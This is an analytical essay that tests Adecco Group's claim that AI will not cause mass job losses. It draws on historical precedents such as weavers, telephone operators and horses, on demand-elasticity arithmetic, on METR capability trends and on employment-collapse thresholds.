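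A company could test how redesigning jobs affects junior employment by choosing at random which departments do it first, then comparing them with the rest a year later. It should count how many juniors each department has hired and kept, because willingness to adapt doesn't guarantee a job.

The same problem affects Adecco's figures on training. Trained users of AI were about twice as likely as untrained ones to credit it with raising their productivity (93% against 47%), but people who find AI useful are also more likely to sign up for a course on it. The share of workers taking part in AI training fell from 77% to 67% in a year, while more workers used AI agents. Adecco Group reported in May that in its separate survey of 2,000 executives, only 39% said they involved employees directly in redesigning jobs.

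Machuel, though optimistic, also cites in passing a World Economic Forum estimate that 59 of every 100 workers will need training by 2030. Of those, 29 could learn new skills in their present role, 19 could move to another one, and 11 risk "being left behind". If the same share held in the OECD countries, which have 670 million workers, about 74 million people would be at risk. Being at risk isn't the same as losing a job, but the number is strikingly large.

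The evidence is better for learning about AI *before* starting work. Frank and colleagues matched graduates to course syllabuses and found that those whose courses covered more of what language models can do found work faster after ChatGPT's release. They also earned more in their first job if it was highly exposed to AI. These graduates may have been more capable to begin with, and the syllabuses date from 2017 or earlier. Even so, the result counts against telling students to avoid every subject that AI is good at.

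Most of the harm to young people seems to come from not being hired, and retraining at work can't help people who don't have a job. Helping them depends on employers creating junior jobs that still include worthwhile work. The UNLEASH article calls for this but names no employer that has done it.

Judging by job adverts, firms that adopted AI have redesigned junior jobs mostly by removing tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the tasks AI can do were disappearing from these firms' adverts for junior posts after 2023. They found no measurable shift of senior tasks into those adverts to replace them.

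## The argument from earlier industrial revolutions

Where AI takes tasks out of jobs, Machuel expects other work to appear in time, mainly because it always has. The argument he gave Revill in July has three steps:

1. Steam, electricity, information technology and the internet transformed work without mass job destruction.
2. AI is the same kind of technology.
3. Nothing in the data so far points to a different outcome.

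He acknowledged to Bain that AI was "accelerating at a speed that nobody has seen before", but saw no reason for this to change the result, since AI also creates complexity that people have to handle. The French Treasury also groups AI with the steam engine and electricity, and expects it to change work gradually.

The argument is broadly right about the past. Machines have taken over most of the work that people did in 1800, and far more people have jobs now than then. But employment survived for particular reasons, and some may not apply to AI.

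### How employment survived earlier machines

Take a factory where 1,000 people make 100,000 shirts a year, and suppose new machines double the number of shirts each person can make. If customers bought no more shirts, the factory would need only 500 people. But if competition forced the factory to pass on the whole saving, the price would halve and customers would buy more.

How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose that productivity rises by a factor a, the price falls in proportion, and e is the same at every price. Then:

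shirts sold change by a factor of a^e

workers needed change by a factor of a^e ÷ a = a^(e−1)

With productivity doubled, a is 2:

| Elasticity (e) | Shirts sold | Workers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 283,000 | 1,414 | +41% |
| 1 | 200,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | about 141,000 | 707 | −29% |

So the same machine can add jobs or remove them, depending on the customers.

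In practice e falls as people own more shirts, because most people who have thirty don't want another. If e were 1.5 for the first doubling of productivity and 0.5 for the next two, the factory would grow from 1,000 workers to 1,414, fall back to 1,000 and then shrink to 707. An industry can take on workers through decades of automation and then start losing them, even if the kind of machine doesn't change. The recent growth in job adverts for software developers could reverse in the same way.

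At e = 0.5, customers buy more shirts but spend 29% less on them, the same percentage as the jobs lost. The two match because spending, which is price times quantity, also changes by a^(e−1). If wages are the factory's only cost, customers have just enough left over to employ the other 293 people at their old pay. But they only do so if they spend it on things that take as much labour to produce. At e = 1.5, the shirt industry gains 414 jobs, but customers are spending money on shirts that they used to spend elsewhere. So elasticity determines which industries people work in, but total employment depends on how much labour all that spending buys.

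That amount falls if machines take over tasks in most industries at once. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have the best-known account of what can raise it again. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which displaces labour. Lower costs then raise demand for the tasks that people still do. Firms also invent new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, which restores some or all of the lost demand for labour. Summarising their work in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020) notes that the labour market may adjust slowly.

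Plenty of evidence shows that new work appears. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. But the 60% figure compares years 78 years apart, so it doesn't show how long people waited for the new work or whether those who lost the old work got it.

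### Weavers, farm workers and clerks

Machines made Britain's handloom weavers, the usual example of workers ruined by machinery, prosperous before they ruined them. *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, by the economic historian Robert Allen (2018), describes how yarn became plentiful in the 1780s, when spinning moved into factories. Weaving was still done by hand, so weavers were in demand, and their earnings rose so much in the 1790s that historians call the period their "golden age". High earnings also made it more profitable to develop a machine to replace them, even a fairly inefficient one. The power loom then made their skill nearly worthless. Joel Mokyr and colleagues, quoted by Autor and Thompson, write that factories wiped out the handloom weavers "quite rapidly" after 1815.

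Machuel's remark that there is no evidence in the data of a different outcome would also have been true of weavers in 1795, whose pay was rising partly because an adjacent stage of production had been automated. A few good years at the start of a technology are weak evidence about its later effects, especially while machines do only part of the process.

Weaving continued as an occupation. By 1902 an American weaver tending seven or eight power looms made over 25 times as much comparable cloth per hour as a weaver with a handloom had a century earlier. In the shirt-factory formula, a 25-fold rise in productivity multiplies employment by five if e is 1.5 and cuts it to a fifth if e is 0.5. Over long periods, then, employment in an occupation depends heavily on how much more of its product people want.

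Farming is the clearest case of people not wanting much more. In 1801, 36% of British workers were in agriculture, according to figures that Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, cites. Today it is around 1%. Machines don't account for all of the fall, since Britain also began to import cheap American grain in the 1870s. Nor did the fall leave a third of the country idle. But it was slow:

(36 − 1) ÷ about 220 years ≈ 0.16 percentage points a year

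About 16 in every 10,000 workers had to find work outside farming each year. At that pace, an occupation can shrink mostly because children choose different work from their parents.

For information technology, another of Machuel's precedents, the two kinds of clerk from Autor and Thompson's essay are useful because the job counts and the pay went in opposite directions:

| Since about 1980 | Employment | Wages |
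|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | −32% | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | +175% | −13% |

Software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic. Fewer people could do the harder work that remained, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing that had required training. Far more people could do the remaining work, which held wages down. Inventory clerks fared better than accounting clerks in number of jobs, so judging the effects of computers by job counts alone would miss what happened to wages.

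### Telephone operators

The best evidence on how a labour market recovers comes from the American telephone system. In 1920 its dominant company, AT&T, was the country's largest employer, and operators, nearly all of them young white women, connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T converted over half of the national network, one city at a time, to dial equipment, which let callers place their own calls.

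Because cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare cities that had switched with similar ones that had not. They used census records for the whole population and followed individual operators from one census to the next, using family trees to trace women who had changed their names when they married.

After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80%. Yet young women in later years were as likely to have a job as before. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, and more worked in restaurants and other food service, often for less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that local wages had to fall much for young women to find other work.

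The women who were already operators did worse, though a city's employment rate for young women would not have shown this. Ten years later, they were less likely to be working than operators in cities without dial equipment, and those still working were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Older operators were especially likely to leave work.

Dial equipment had little effect on productivity or on the price of calls, so cheap telephone service can't explain the new jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea that firms find new uses for labour when automation makes it plentiful. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) add in the working paper that typing and waiting at tables were existing occupations, which spread to new places.

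This is the strongest historical support for Machuel's view. It is also support with conditions. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing, and where the Great Depression had reduced demand. The shock was also small relative to the labour market. Operators made up around 2% of young women's employment:

2% × 50 to 80% = 1 to 1.6% of young women's jobs

Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that, because turnover was high, the switch to dial equipment may have closed off a first job for as many as 10 to 15% of the women in the most affected age groups. The labor market absorbed this serious loss of entry-level work, but women had other office jobs to go to, which the dial equipment could not do.

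### Sixty years of slow wages

Adecco's white paper predicts that AI will "ultimately" raise real wages, meaning wages after allowing for prices. The British record gives an idea of how long that can take. Allen calls the early industrial decades "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. His figures are:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
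|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |
| Whole period | +177% | +150% |

Over 120 years, wages nearly kept up with output. But a worker who was 20 in 1780 would have been 80 before the period of good wage growth began.

In Allen's explanation, new machines raised the return on capital from around 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Profits took a growing share of national income, while workers' share fell from about 60% to about 50% before it recovered. Capital owners reinvested much of their profits, and wages began to rise in line with output only when the country had built up enough capital to suit the new technology.

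Crafts disputes much of this. Using newer estimates, he finds that output per worker rose by about 38% between 1780 and 1840. Allen's own cost-of-living index gives a wage rise of 18%, and two other sets of estimates give 35% and 46.5%. If the 46.5% figure were right, wages would have grown faster than output per worker and there would have been no pause, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of those two sets.

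He also argues that Allen used the wrong prices to measure the workers' share. The prices of manufactured goods such as cotton cloth fell fast, but workers spent much of their pay on other things, and Britain exported a lot of the cloth. Workers could therefore buy little more for their families, even though employers still spent about as large a share of their sales on wages. With this correction, the workers' share rises slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44.4%.

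Crafts is probably right that the pause was milder than Allen's figures imply, which makes the steam age somewhat less of a warning but also much less reassuring. In his account, living standards improved slowly because productivity grew by under 0.4% a year for the six decades after 1770, with steam making little difference until after 1830. If so, Britain in those decades is no precedent for a technology that raises productivity quickly. It shows that workers kept their jobs when machines spread over several generations, while the population was also growing fast.

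### The 1.9 million new AI jobs

If AI is creating work as earlier technologies did, some of it should already exist. For its 1.9 million new AI-related jobs between 2022 and 2025, Adecco Group cites LinkedIn's chief operating officer, Dan Shapero (2026), in *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*, who counts 1.3 million new roles and also more than 600,000 new data-centre jobs. Adecco almost certainly added the two:

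1.3 million + 0.6 million = 1.9 million

The dates don't fit, though, because LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026) counts the 1.3 million from 2023 to 2025 but the data-centre jobs over a single year. The sum may also count some people twice, because the press release, LinkedIn's *A New World of Work* (2026), lists data-centre technicians among the 1.3 million, although the full report's breakdown has no such category.

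Some 774,000 of the jobs, or 59%, are for data annotators, who label examples that developers use to train AI systems. The rest are AI engineers, heads of AI, "AI forensic analysts" and "forward-deployed" engineers and managers, who fit AI into a company's work. LinkedIn calls all of these "highly skilled jobs", which seems generous when most are in annotation. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) puts an annotator's median pay at $51,000 and describes AI jobs as a small part of the labour market.

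Other definitions would give a much smaller number. *LinkedIn data*, a methods page on the OECD's AI website, defines an AI job as one that requires AI skills, such as machine learning engineer or data scientist. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts only jobs that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI. Most annotators and data-centre technicians would probably meet neither definition. Without the annotators, LinkedIn's 1.3 million falls to about 530,000.

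It is also unclear how many of these jobs are additional. A data scientist's change of title to "AI engineer" could appear as a new AI job, or an employer may have cut another post to pay for an annotator. LinkedIn describes the data-centre jobs as net new, but that presumably means net within data centres.

Even taken at face value, 1.9 million jobs equals only 0.3% of the 670 million jobs in the OECD countries, although LinkedIn counts jobs worldwide. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues found that executives in just four countries expect AI to remove about 1.75 million jobs over three years.

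This does little to weaken the historical argument, which never depended on jobs making the new machines. The young women who would have become telephone operators mostly became secretaries and waitresses, not telephone engineers. If AI follows the same pattern, most of the new jobs will be unrelated to AI and won't appear in a count of AI jobs.

### Horses

The economist Wassily Leontief drew a less reassuring comparison, arguing that machines could replace human labour as tractors replaced horses on farms.

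Horses remained in demand during the early industrial revolution. Railways replaced them on long journeys but created work for them carrying goods and passengers to and from stations. An observer in 1900 could have pointed out that steam had transformed horses' work without causing mass unemployment among them. Then the petrol engine took over hauling, ploughing and short journeys, and no new tasks appeared in which horses had the advantage.

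Horses could still pull carts, but nobody keeps a horse that costs $8 a day to feed if a tractor does a day's work for $5. Similarly, people may well always be relatively better at something, even if machines are better at everything. This is a common defence of human work, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on.

AI could resemble the petrol engine in this respect if it can do the new tasks as well as the old ones. Autor and Thompson argue that AI is new because it learns from examples, whereas people had to spell out every step for earlier machines. It can therefore pick up skills that people have but can't put into words. Earlier machines such as the telephone exchange could not learn a different job, such as typing. If an office thinks of a new task in 2027, it may give it to an AI agent from the first day, and the task would then create no jobs for people.

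In chess, teams of a person and a computer briefly beat either one alone, as Autor and Thompson describe, but soon the computer was better without the person. They suspect that customer service may be heading the same way. If so, the results of experiments in which AI makes call-centre staff more productive may reflect a temporary stage.

AI also differs in breadth, because it affects many kinds of office work at once. Dial telephones did not affect typing, so young women could become typists instead. Displaced bookkeepers may find related occupations shrinking too, and end up competing for jobs that need less training. Unemployment might not rise as a result, since jobs could be plentiful while pay falls, as with the inventory clerks.

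The speed of change may matter most. If, hypothetically, AI removed a third of today's jobs over ten years, about 3.3% of workers would have to change occupation each year, roughly twenty times the rate at which workers left British farming. People who fear this, whom Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "the alarmed", think AI may replace all the tasks in some jobs and that new companies built around AI could force older ones to follow. Job losses may also be concentrated in recessions. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession.

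### Why people may not go the way of horses

Unlike horses, people buy things, and their choices decide what the economy produces. Some of what they want is the work of other people. Parents may prefer a human teacher even if software teaches fractions better, and few people want to watch robots play football. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people can spend more on human work, just as the shirt buyers spent their savings elsewhere.

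This is a good reason to expect some human work to survive whatever happens, but it is less clear that there would be enough of it. Roughly 60% of the value that industrialised economies produce goes to labour, according to Autor and Thompson, so if pay collapsed, many of the customers for human teachers and footballers would lose the money to pay them. Owners of AI companies would have plenty of money, but they would have time for only a limited number of lessons and football matches.

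Bottlenecks are a stronger defence for now. Suppose a surveyor's report takes ten hours, and AI can do everything except a one-hour visit to the building. Someone still has to make the visit, so however good the software gets, a surveyor can complete at most ten times as many reports. A tenfold rise in productivity triples the number of surveyors if e is 1.5 and cuts it by two thirds if e is 0.5. So a bottleneck keeps an occupation from disappearing, but it protects the people in that occupation only if customers want much more of their work.

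Companies also reorganise slowly. Mechanical call switching existed in the 1880s, but AT&T did not begin to adopt it until the late 1910s and took nearly a century to automate the work fully (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). An earlier draft, *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2022), traces much of the delay to the operators' links with nearly every other part of the business, which meant that AT&T could not replace them with machines without changing how those other parts worked.

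Most firms today have similarly tangled organisations, which is one reason few have gone far with AI. But AT&T had to install heavy equipment in thousands of exchanges and put a dial on every telephone, and it faced little competition for most of that time. A company can start using an AI model in an afternoon, and a start-up has no old organisation to change. Large firms will probably take years or decades to adapt, rather than a century, and customers will switch to AI-based rivals in the meantime.

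### What four precedents can establish

Machuel lists four technologies, and two of them, information technology and the internet, are hard to separate. That is very little to generalise from. For such cases, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the chance of another success after n successes in n trials as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

four precedents: 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 83%

three precedents: 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

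These percentages aren't usable as employment forecasts. But four successes in a row are compatible with a 17 to 20% chance of mass job destruction, which would be reason for governments to prepare. Adding older inventions to the list would lower that chance without making the estimate much more useful, because the rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones. The earlier machines couldn't learn most of the work that displaced people might have moved on to, so those cases can't show what happens when a machine can.

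The record is much stronger evidence against a cruder argument, that a machine which takes over a job's tasks must reduce the total number of jobs. Two centuries of evidence count against that, and people who predict a collapse need to explain why demand and new tasks would not replace the lost jobs this time. The record is less reassuring for anyone now in an exposed job. When Machuel says that technologies create as many jobs as they destroy "over time", he is adding up jobs that different people hold, sometimes decades apart.

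Looking for the mechanism that created new jobs in the past would be more informative. After dial telephones arrived, industries that had never employed secretaries started hiring them. Economists could use payroll records to check whether young people who would once have gone into programming or customer service are now working in industries that seldom hired people like them, and what they earn there.

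## What would have to happen for employment to collapse

Adecco does allow for a future in which AI breaks with the pattern of steam and electricity. It is one of the white paper's four scenarios, which cover "the next decade", as Adecco Group puts it on the download page. In the press release, Adecco Group gives each scenario a sentence:

| Scenario | What happens | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
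| Flourishing Economy | AI raises productivity and workers keep retraining | More | Not stated |
| Capital Rules | AI automates routine work before new work appears | Fewer, then recovering | Not stated |
| Walled Garden | Employers depend on a few AI platforms | Stable | Less dynamic, and people change jobs less |
| Deus Ex Machina | Highly autonomous AI and robots replace labour at scale | Far fewer | Not stated |

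In the release, Adecco gives no probabilities for the scenarios, no figures for jobs or pay, and no warning signs for recognizing which scenario is approaching. It calls Deus Ex Machina "the least consistent with current evidence", which could mean a 1% chance or a 20% chance, and a government would prepare very differently for each.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) looks only as far as 2030. Its scenarios vary how fast AI progresses and whether workers are ready for it, and mass displacement occurs only when progress is fast and workers are unprepared. The report also found that about 54% of business executives, the sort of people who buy Adecco's services, expect AI to displace existing jobs, while 24% expect it to create new ones. So at least 30% expect displacement but not new jobs. While 45% expect AI to raise profit margins, only 12% expect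 it to raise wages, so few share Adecco's optimism about pay.

### A number for collapse

Machuel told Reuters that no "job apocalypse" was on the horizon, but did not say how many jobs would have to go before the phrase applied. Past peaks in American unemployment give a scale. The last column is the number of extra people who would be out of work if the rate rose to the same level from the 4.0% of November 2026:

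| Peak | US unemployment rate | Extra people out of work today |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | 10.0% | about 10 million |
| April 2020 | 14.8% | about 19 million |
| 1933 | about 25% | about 36 million |

How long high unemployment lasts matters as much as how high it goes. In 2020 the rate fell back below 7% by the end of the year, largely because employers called back people they had sent home. After 2009 the rate took six years to return to 5%.

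A reasonable threshold for a collapse is unemployment of 10% or more for at least two years, or an equal loss of jobs that doesn't show up in the unemployment rate because people stop looking for work. By that definition, the United States narrowly avoided a collapse after 2008. Across the OECD countries, a collapse would require a net loss of about 36 million jobs, or 5.4% of the total, which would lower the employment rate from 72% to about 68%.

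Whether AI could do this depends on how fast it displaces people and how long they then wait for other work:

extra people out of work ≈ people displaced per year × average wait in years

If displaced workers stayed unemployed for six months on average, about 1.7 million people a month would have to be displaced to keep an extra 10 million unemployed in the United States. That is more than all the layoffs and discharges in October 2026. If the average were eighteen months, the number would be about 555,000 a month, still about fourteen times the number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the record month of May.

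Employment could fall sharply without any increase in dismissals. If people lost jobs at today's rate but took two and a half times as long to find new ones, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 10%.

Capital Rules could therefore also end in a collapse, even though Adecco calls Deus Ex Machina the most disruptive scenario. If AI displaced 1.5% of workers a year and new work took five years to arrive, 7.5% of workers would be waiting for it at any one time, well over the threshold.

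In Deus Ex Machina, employment collapses only if AI displaces workers quickly and they wait a long time for new jobs. AI would have to do whole jobs reliably, cost less than the people who do them now and spread quickly through the economy. There would also have to be too little new work for the people it displaced.

### Whole jobs, done reliably

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much work AI can do unaided. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this measure, the "50% time horizon", as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, its time horizon is five hours.

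In January 2026, when the longest time on record for an AI model was five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the guess already felt much too low.

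METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR had added longer tasks to its tests, so the comparison with January isn't exact. Extending the trend from a working week of 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 gives:

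2,000 ÷ 40 = 50, or about 5.6 doublings

5.6 × 3.6 months ≈ 20 months

If the trend held, AI would complete year-long software projects half the time by the summer of 2028.

Reanalyses of METR's data find much the same trend in time horizons but make the horizons' absolute levels less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because the horizons double so quickly, an error that large would shift the date for reaching any given level by only about four months.

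*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty, so time horizons could quickly rise from two minutes to thirty without models improving much. Beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length, so the past year's growth in time horizons, from five hours to a week, can't be explained that way.

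A larger problem is that METR's main tests mostly use software tasks that a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for sharing the results as though AI were about to replace much of the office workforce. METR's own new tests of judgment support the criticism. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

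Real work seems to be harder for AI than tests are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's measure with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. If AI improved as fast at real work as it does on tests, that gap would mean a delay of only about a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend on tests predicts, so the delay could be much longer.

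*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six leading models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for an employee. This is the most direct test of whether AI can hold down a job, and so far the answer is no, at least for research jobs. The result might be different for other work, such as processing insurance claims.

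AI doesn't have to do a whole job to reduce the number of people an employer needs, however. Take a task that occupies a person for 40 hours and that AI gets right half the time. Someone checks the result and redoes it if it is wrong:

checking takes 4 hours: 4 + (0.5 × 40) = 24 hours of human work

checking takes 25 hours: 25 + (0.5 × 40) = 45 hours of human work

In the first case, AI saves 40% of the labour even though it fails half the time. In the second, the employer would do better without it. A programmer can often run a test to see whether code works, but someone checking a hiring decision or a market forecast may have to redo most of the thinking. So AI's weakness in judgment protects jobs partly by making its work time-consuming to check.

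### Lower cost than people

Agents that work for long stretches can cost more than staff. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage were using over $7,000 worth of coding agents a day by the end of August 2026, up from about $1,000 at the start of the summer. At $7,000 a day, 250 working days would come to $1.75 million per researcher, which is more than most accounts departments would pay to avoid hiring a clerk.

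OpenAI presumably pays less than the list price for its own models, and extra speed in AI research is worth almost any amount of money. Routine office tasks need far less computing. Cost may therefore be a barrier to replacing highly skilled people on long projects, but it probably won't protect the jobs of people who do short, repetitive tasks. That barrier won't last long if the price of the same performance keeps falling.

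### Robots

Software that does office work could cause a collapse on its own. If a third of the jobs in OECD countries consist mainly of computer work, which is an assumption, the 36 million losses would be about one in six of those computer jobs. Such software could not cause Deus Ex Machina by itself, because replacing labour in general would also require machines that can lift patients, repair roofs and clean hotel rooms.

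Robots are much further behind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that by next year AI will be able to control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. This is still a prediction, even from someone at a leading AI company, which suggests that robots can't yet do such jobs that fast.

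Manufacturers would also have to build enough robots, but the barrier is more likely to be what robots can do. Factories around the world install roughly half a million industrial robots a year. If one robot working two shifts replaced two people, replacing 36 million workers would take 18 million robots, or 36 years of installations at that pace. But the world makes around 90 million motor vehicles a year, so manufacturers could build robots far faster if the robots were worth buying.

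### Speed, law and trust

Adecco could accept that AI will improve quickly and still deny that employment will collapse, because employers take much longer to reorganise than AI companies take to release a model. It is a good reply. Suppose that AI eventually replaces 30% of today's jobs, and that each displaced person waits two years for other work:

over 20 years: 1.5% displaced a year × 2 years = 3% out of work

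over 5 years: 6% displaced a year × 2 years = 12% out of work

The same technology causes a bad but bearable decade in the first case and a collapse in the second. At 1.5% a year, employers would have to dismiss very few people, since about 2.5% of workers retire each year if a career lasts 40 years. Young people would bear most of the loss, because employers wouldn't replace everyone who retired.

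Several things could hold employers to the slower pace. In many countries only a doctor may prescribe certain drugs, and only a qualified auditor may sign a company's accounts. European employers generally have to consult staff before large redundancies. Customers may insist on dealing with a person when the stakes are high, and a company remains liable for its software's mistakes. Four years after ChatGPT's release, only about a quarter of American firms use AI in any part of the business.

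These delays affect when people will lose their work more than whether they will. They are also shortest in the office work that AI does best, which rarely needs a licence and never needs a new machine. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% six months earlier. Anthropic's staff are among the keenest users of AI anywhere, so other companies won't move as fast. But the rise shows that little besides the model's ability was holding back adoption at Anthropic.

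Adecco is also in an odd position to rely on slow AI adoption, because it sells services that speed adoption up. If Adecco and its competitors succeed, the delay that protects workers will get shorter.

### Too little new work

People displaced by earlier machines, or at least the generation after them, eventually found other work. Nobody has good evidence on whether this will happen with more capable AI, since that depends on what the AI still can't do. The people it displaces would need tasks that employers will still pay them for, and they would need to learn those tasks faster than AI does.

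At the moment, people have an advantage in learning. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects AI to surpass human experts by 2030, says it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. His reason, given in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), is that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. A new employee, by contrast, gets better at the job over six months. If AI systems learned on the job as people do, the wait in the formula above could become very long.

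Anyone who is sure that new work will appear has to explain what work people would do if AI could learn the new jobs too. Adecco's answer is "orchestration, oversight and integration", meaning directing, checking and connecting AI systems. These jobs exist because today's AI needs supervision, so they may not protect employment if future AI doesn't need it.

### Weaker machines as evidence about stronger ones

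Machuel's forecast rests partly on the lack of any sign so far of "a different scenario with AI", as he put it to Revill. The data come from firms and workers using the AI of 2023 to early 2026, much of it chatbots. To forecast the effects of the next ten years' AI from these data, Machuel has to assume that AI's effect on jobs will grow only gradually as it improves.

Employment could hold steady, or rise, through years of improvement in AI and then fall in the last stage, when software can do entire jobs. If software does 90% of an accountant's work, the employer still needs accountants, and they may even become more valuable, but there is no reason to employ one once the software does all of it.

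Stable employment in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against Deus Ex Machina. Say that someone thinks it has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. If it is coming, the chance that employment would still look normal in 2026 is perhaps 90%, since the necessary AI doesn't exist yet. If it isn't coming, the chance is perhaps 98%. Having seen normal employment, they should revise the 20% to:

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 19%

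The inputs are guesses, but the result would change much more only for someone who expected visible damage by now. Adecco's evidence weighs heavily against predictions of mass unemployment in 2025 or 2026, but very little against predictions of it in 2032.

Pessimists can make the same mistake in reverse by extending METR's trend for ten years. That would give 33 doublings, and AI would be able to do tasks that would take a person well over a hundred million years. The trend will stop being meaningful long before then. A trend in test results shows that AI will probably be much better in two years, which is enough to undermine a ten-year forecast based on old data but not enough to make a new one.

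### Forecasts, and who makes them

The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in May 2025. He said that AI could eliminate half of all junior office jobs within one to five years, according to Oman Observer's *AI's arrival at work reshaping employers' hunt for talent*. He also told Axios that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% in the same period.

Losing half of those entry-level jobs would not be enough to raise unemployment to 10%. In the American payroll data, people aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations held about 4.2% of all jobs. If half of those jobs disappeared and nobody found another, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 6%. With twice as many entry-level office jobs, it would reach about 8%. Many experienced workers would also have to lose their jobs for unemployment to reach 10 or 20%. Amodei's period runs to May 2030, so it is too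 early to call him wrong, but a year and a half has passed with little sign of unemployment on that scale.

More recent forecasts mostly concern what AI will be able to do:

| Who | When | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | The same | 10 to 20% |
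| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation by 2040 | 50% (median) |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030 | None given |

An "intelligence explosion" is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether this loop could run for long on a fixed supply of chips. Earlier in the year, Patel thought such AI was "at least the better part of a decade" away. He changed his mind partly because AI made such rapid progress in mathematics. He was also partly persuaded by METR, which concluded after three months inside Anthropic that the company's rate of progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in a year, mostly because of AI.

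None of these forecasts is about employment, and because of the delays described above, employers could take years to use AI for every job after it becomes able to do them all. But even Erdil, the sceptic of the group, gives the AI that Deus Ex Machina requires a 10 to 20% chance of arriving within three years. If he is roughly right, Adecco should at least estimate the probability of that scenario.

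The executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut jobs by 0.7% over three years, about an eighth of the cut a collapse would require. They know their own firms well but are no better placed than anyone else to predict what AI will do in 2029.

Almost everyone making these forecasts has something to sell. Amodei's company earns more if employers believe its models can replace staff, and Newsroom America notes that the company recently went public. But an AI company that frightens the public also risks regulation, so self-interest doesn't fully explain Amodei's warning.

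Staffing companies have the opposite interest. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic of ManpowerGroup, one of Adecco's largest competitors, responded to Amodei by saying, "If history shows us one thing, it's most of these forecasts are wrong." That objection also applies to staffing companies' own reassuring forecasts. Erdil's estimate deserves some extra weight because his employer would presumably welcome a bolder one.

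### The earliest signs

The unemployment rate would be among the last figures to show a collapse. Roughly in order, these would probably change first:

| Sign | Late 2026 | What would be worrying |
|---|---|---|
| AI tried on real office work | No model meets Epoch AI's standard for an employee | Models meet it at many kinds of company |
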